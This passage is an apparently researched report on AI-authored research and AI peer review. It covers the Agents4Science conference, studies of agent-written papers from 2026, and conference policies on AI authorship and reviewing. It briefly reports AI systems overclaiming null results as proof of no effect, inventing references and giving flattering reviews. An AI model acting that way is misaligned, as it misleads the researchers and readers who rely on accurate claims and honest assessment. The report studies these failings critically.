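The Agents4Science comparison has two other weaknesses. For 62 of the 247 papers, no human paper met the full matching rule, so the team used a looser match. The team also read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the AI papers from PDFs. Missing cross-references were the strongest single sign of an AI paper, so if the reconstruction lost some cross-references, it would exaggerate the difference. A check on 18 papers found that the reconstruction recovered nearly all the headings, but this does not show how many cross-references it recovered.

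### What has changed since the 2025 models

Newer agents have had mixed results with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), expert reviewers gave two agent-written machine-learning papers a 2 and a 1 on the same six-point scale. They criticised poorly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and prose so dense that it was hard to tell what the agents had done.

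A much larger study appeared in November 2026. For *A Society of AI Scientists*, 35 human-run laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks, and the agents wrote 936 papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives details of both findings.

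Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for keeping their claims in line with the evidence. They scored 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Unlike the human papers in *Science or Slop?*, these preprints had not been selected for acceptance at leading venues, so the comparison is fairer.

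However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges are also a weakness, because the two Gemini judges read only the text, and the study found that 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges all failed a simple test with scrambled words.

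The difference in new ideas was much larger in a comparison of papers on continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, so this comparison has the same bias as *Science or Slop?*. Overclaiming also continued. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

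AI has advanced most clearly in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten research problems, all produced by an unreleased model for roughly $2,000 in computing. Humans prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then wrote proofs in the Lean language that a computer can check.

A reader still has to check that the code proves what the paper states. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that the code for OpenAI's November preprint on matrix multiplication covers a narrower class of calculations than the preprint's theorem.

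These results go well beyond anything at Agents4Science, and they make it hard to argue that AI cannot produce new ideas. They are weaker evidence against Wechsler's doubt about scientific questions, because the model was solving problems that already interested mathematicians.

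## Objections to AI authorship and to the design of the experiment

Most of the critics discussed so far found fault with the papers or the reviews. Others objected to the idea of the conference, and several of their objections would apply even if every paper had been excellent.

### Authorship and responsibility

Hussein Abbass, who has worked on AI for 35 years and teaches at UNSW Canberra, accepts that AI makes scientific discoveries but objects to calling it an author. He told Scimex that academic authorship has "four corners": contribution, integrity, accountability and consent. An AI can contribute, but nobody can hold it accountable, it has no will and so can't consent, and it can't guarantee integrity without human oversight.

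The Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, takes the same position in its guidelines on generative AI. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington who helped develop the guidelines, told the Science Media Centre that under them such systems are "neither authors nor co-authors", because authorship implies agency and responsibility.

Knott nevertheless thought the guidelines allowed the conference, provided that people understood it as an experiment. He saw its purpose as evaluating AI authors and reviewers, not promoting them. The event would go against the guidelines if people took the papers for ordinary research, and he worried that journalists and the public would.

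This is the best reply to Abbass, and it fits the organisers' own description of the conference as a low-risk place to study mistakes. But the conference also had acceptance decisions, spotlight talks and best-paper awards, like any other. Someone who finds one of the 48 papers online in a few years could easily mistake it for normal peer-reviewed work. And since the rules welcomed papers with no human input, it isn't clear who would have to correct an error in such a paper.

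The organisers could also have made the use of AI transparent without requiring AI authors. Every accepted paper lists an AI first, even those whose authors reported that humans did most of the work in at least one stage. The checklist gives much more information about what the AI did than the author line does, and a paper with only human authors could include the same checklist.

Jonathan Harlen adds that copyright in Australia and the US requires a human author, so people who leave the writing to an AI may not own the result. He would prefer a law like the UK's 1988 act, which treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

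### Whether it was scholarship

Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems at the University of Sydney, called the conference an amusing curiosity at best and a parody of science at worst. He argues that science is a collective human activity of interpretation, judgement and critique, and that automating it means treating the process of inquiry as irrelevant so long as the outputs look statistically valid. He also says that LLMs only produce plausible text from patterns in past data, so making them authors or reviewers confuses "the illusion of reason with reason itself".

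The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to maintain that LLMs discover nothing. Armin Chitizadeh had already pointed out that researchers have used AI to prove mathematical statements since the 1950s. No result by an AI could refute Ciriello's claim that scholarship needs human interpretation, but the event had more human critique than he allowed for when he commented two days beforehand. Min Min Fong, for instance, used the kind of judgement he has in mind when she caught her AI's mistake about the towing-fee policy.

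Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University agreed that presenting and discussing research are deeply human activities, and thought that assigning them to AI devalued them. He would have preferred a simulation or demonstration within a human-led conference. Andrew Lensen saw an advantage in a separate event, because researchers could study AI authors and reviewers without affecting existing conferences. That seems fairer to human authors, since an unreliable AI reviewer at an ordinary conference could keep their papers from being published. But De Silva's version would have let researchers compare AI papers with human ones, a scientific advantage he didn't mention.

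Simon McCallum, who lectures in software engineering at Victoria University of Wellington, thinks critics should not base their objections on quality, because that will be "a losing battle". He values conferences as places where researchers meet, inspire one another and hold one another to account. He says that watching a weightlifter can be inspiring, but we expect a forklift to move the same weight. He read some of the papers and found interesting content in them, but missed the conversations and compared the event to playing cards against a computer.

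McCallum's objection is the least likely of these to become outdated, and the programme only partly addressed it. The conference included live discussion, but most accepted papers had no talk, and there was no rebuttal stage.

The conference also had defenders. David Powers preferred its disclosure rules to a ban, and Chitizadeh said after attending that it had helped to break the taboo around using AI. He had earlier compared researchers' reluctance to admit AI use to the secrecy of the alchemists. Paul Salmon, who studies human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast, first reacted with horror but came to accept that it was important to explore AI's capacity for science. None of these arguments requires an AI to be an author, so one could agree with Powers and Chitizadeh about openness and with Abbass about authorship.

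### What the design could not measure

Submitters chose whether to take part and which results to send in, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often an agent that starts a project produces a sound paper. Trehan and Chopra, unusually, reported that they started four projects to get one paper. A question on the form about abandoned attempts would have helped estimate how often projects fail.

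Chitizadeh complained that participants tended to rely on ChatGPT and other LLMs, even in studies where another AI technique could have given stronger results. He compared this to driving a screw with a hammer. The conference tested what LLMs could do in 2025 and provides little evidence about AI in science more broadly.

A more serious weakness is that the organisers included no human-written papers. GPT-5's scores were low, but nobody knows what it would have given a similar set of human papers. The human experts also knew from the conference's rules that every paper was meant to be AI-led, which could have made them harsher or more forgiving. Mixing in fifty human papers, with authorship hidden, would have partly solved both problems.

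The organisers judged their own experiment. They instructed the AI reviewers, made the final decisions, chose the prizewinners and wrote the main report. Zou develops research agents, and he and Bianchi both list the computing company Together AI as an affiliation. Bianchi and colleagues declare no competing interests. They did report results that look bad for AI, such as the invented references and Gemini's flattery, and they published the papers and reviews so others could check their figures.

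### A randomised trial and a blind test

Matthew Gombolay, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a better way to study AI reviewing, according to Smithsonian magazine. An existing conference would randomly assign papers to human or AI review, then see which led to more breakthroughs. Because random assignment makes the two groups of papers similar on average, the reviewing would be the likely reason if one group did better later.

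Breakthroughs are an impractical measure for this trial because they are rare and take years to recognise. Suppose that 1% of the papers accepted after human review turned out to be breakthroughs, and 1.5% of those accepted after AI review. The trial would need about 7,700 accepted papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 6,552 papers in total in 2026. Expert ratings or citations would be more practical measures. The trial would also not test AI authorship unless the conference included AI-written papers.

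Kim and colleagues ran a related trial at ICML 2026, in which they randomly assigned some of the reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One policy banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. The other let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Acceptance rates were nearly the same under the two policies (27.0% and 26.5%), though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer.

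In an anonymous survey afterwards, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use. The two groups therefore behaved more alike than intended, which would tend to hide any effect.

NeurIPS designed another such experiment for 2026. For each paper, reviewers who consent are randomly assigned no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing which of the three each reviewer had. But a human still writes every review in both experiments, so neither tests AI review as a replacement, which Gombolay asked about.

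Lu, Lu and colleagues had already tested AI authorship at ICLR 2025, as they describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). They submitted three papers by their system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop on the limitations of deep learning. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board gave permission. The human reviewers knew that AI had written some of the workshop's 43 papers, but not which ones.

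One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team withdrew its papers, as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for AI-generated papers. Agents4Science instead published its AI papers to help develop those standards.

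The workshop test included human-written papers and blind reviewing, which Agents4Science lacked. It showed that an AI-written paper can pass ordinary peer review, at least at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepted 32%.

Three papers from one system can't show how often this would happen. Three average submissions to this workshop would have had about two acceptances, but by chance they would have had one or none about 22% of the time. The team also picked the most promising ideas and results at each stage, although it did not edit the papers. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could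 do as well.

Agents4Science had papers from many teams and subjects, and an account of who did what, so it was much better suited to finding out how AI research goes wrong. It couldn't show whether the AI papers were worse than human ones. To find that out, a conference would need to run a larger version of the workshop test, with AI papers from many teams.

### What conferences allowed in late 2026

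Major conferences still want a human to take responsibility for each paper. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use any tool to prepare a paper but makes them responsible for all of its text, figures and references, so its handbook says that "agents and LLMs cannot be authors". For its 2026 conference, ICLR required a human author for accountability even when an LLM produces an entire piece of research. As written, this policy seems to let an AI do all the work if a person discloses this and takes responsibility, which is looser than the ban on purely AI-written papers that the ICLR workshop chair mentioned.

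Disclosure rules have moved closer to what Powers wanted. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce that FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is dropping its ban on LLM-generated text. Authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and remain fully responsible for it, but they still can't list an AI as an author.

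Reviewers have less freedom than authors to use LLMs. Both of ICML's 2026 policies forbid reviewers to delegate their judgement to an LLM, and ICML can reject the submissions of reviewers who break the rules. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help, but reviewers who use an LLM must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. ICLR suggests that they consider submitting that assessment instead of using an LLM.

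AI reviews are more welcome as an addition to human ones. Under the timetable in the *Call for Papers* for AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, authors will receive an AI review alongside the other reviews. ICLR instead offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the 2027 deadline, which reviewers would not see. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report that 94% of participants in an earlier pilot at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Bianchi and colleagues had themselves suggested using AI reviews as a check before submission.

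### A successor, and the fate of the checklist

In August 2026, the Agents4Science website had still not announced a second conference. Two of its authors, Trehan and Chopra, helped to organise a similar event in India, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc). Chopra's research group, Lossfunk, and the university BITS Pilani planned it as an online meeting for July 2026. CAISc's *Conference For AI Scientists* names the Stanford event as the inspiration for CAISc, and *AI Across The Scientific Method*, also from CAISc, lists Bianchi as a panellist.

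CAISc's *Call For Papers* adds a separate track for problems with checkable solutions, such as open problems in mathematics, where a program compares each solution with the best known human or machine result before a human reviews it. This provides part of the comparison that Agents4Science lacked. The other track keeps Agents4Science's order of AI reviewers first and human experts second. The call also loosens the authorship rule, so a paper qualifies if AI gave substantial support to a significant part of the work, even when a human is the primary author.

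CAISc requires one checklist on what the AI did and another on where humans intervened, so it has borrowed at least the idea of the Agents4Science form. Bianchi and colleagues recommended that journals use a similar checklist, but none appears to have adopted it.

ICLR 2027 requires a disclosure section that is the closest equivalent at a major conference, though ICLR does not mention Agents4Science as a model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists dozens of research tasks. Authors must say whether they used AI for tasks such as designing experiments or interpreting results, but ICLR only recommends disclosure for drafting text. Authors report which tasks involved AI, not what percentage of the work it did, so the format avoids the problem of defining what the percentages in the A-to-D scale measure. But the list has a single entry for proposing or refining hypotheses,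 so unless authors add detail, readers can't tell whether the AI came up with the idea or only improved it.

Both forms also depend on honest answers. NeurIPS warns in its policy on position papers that reviewers of a recognisably AI-generated paper have little choice but to take the authors' word that they checked every line and that the ideas are their own.
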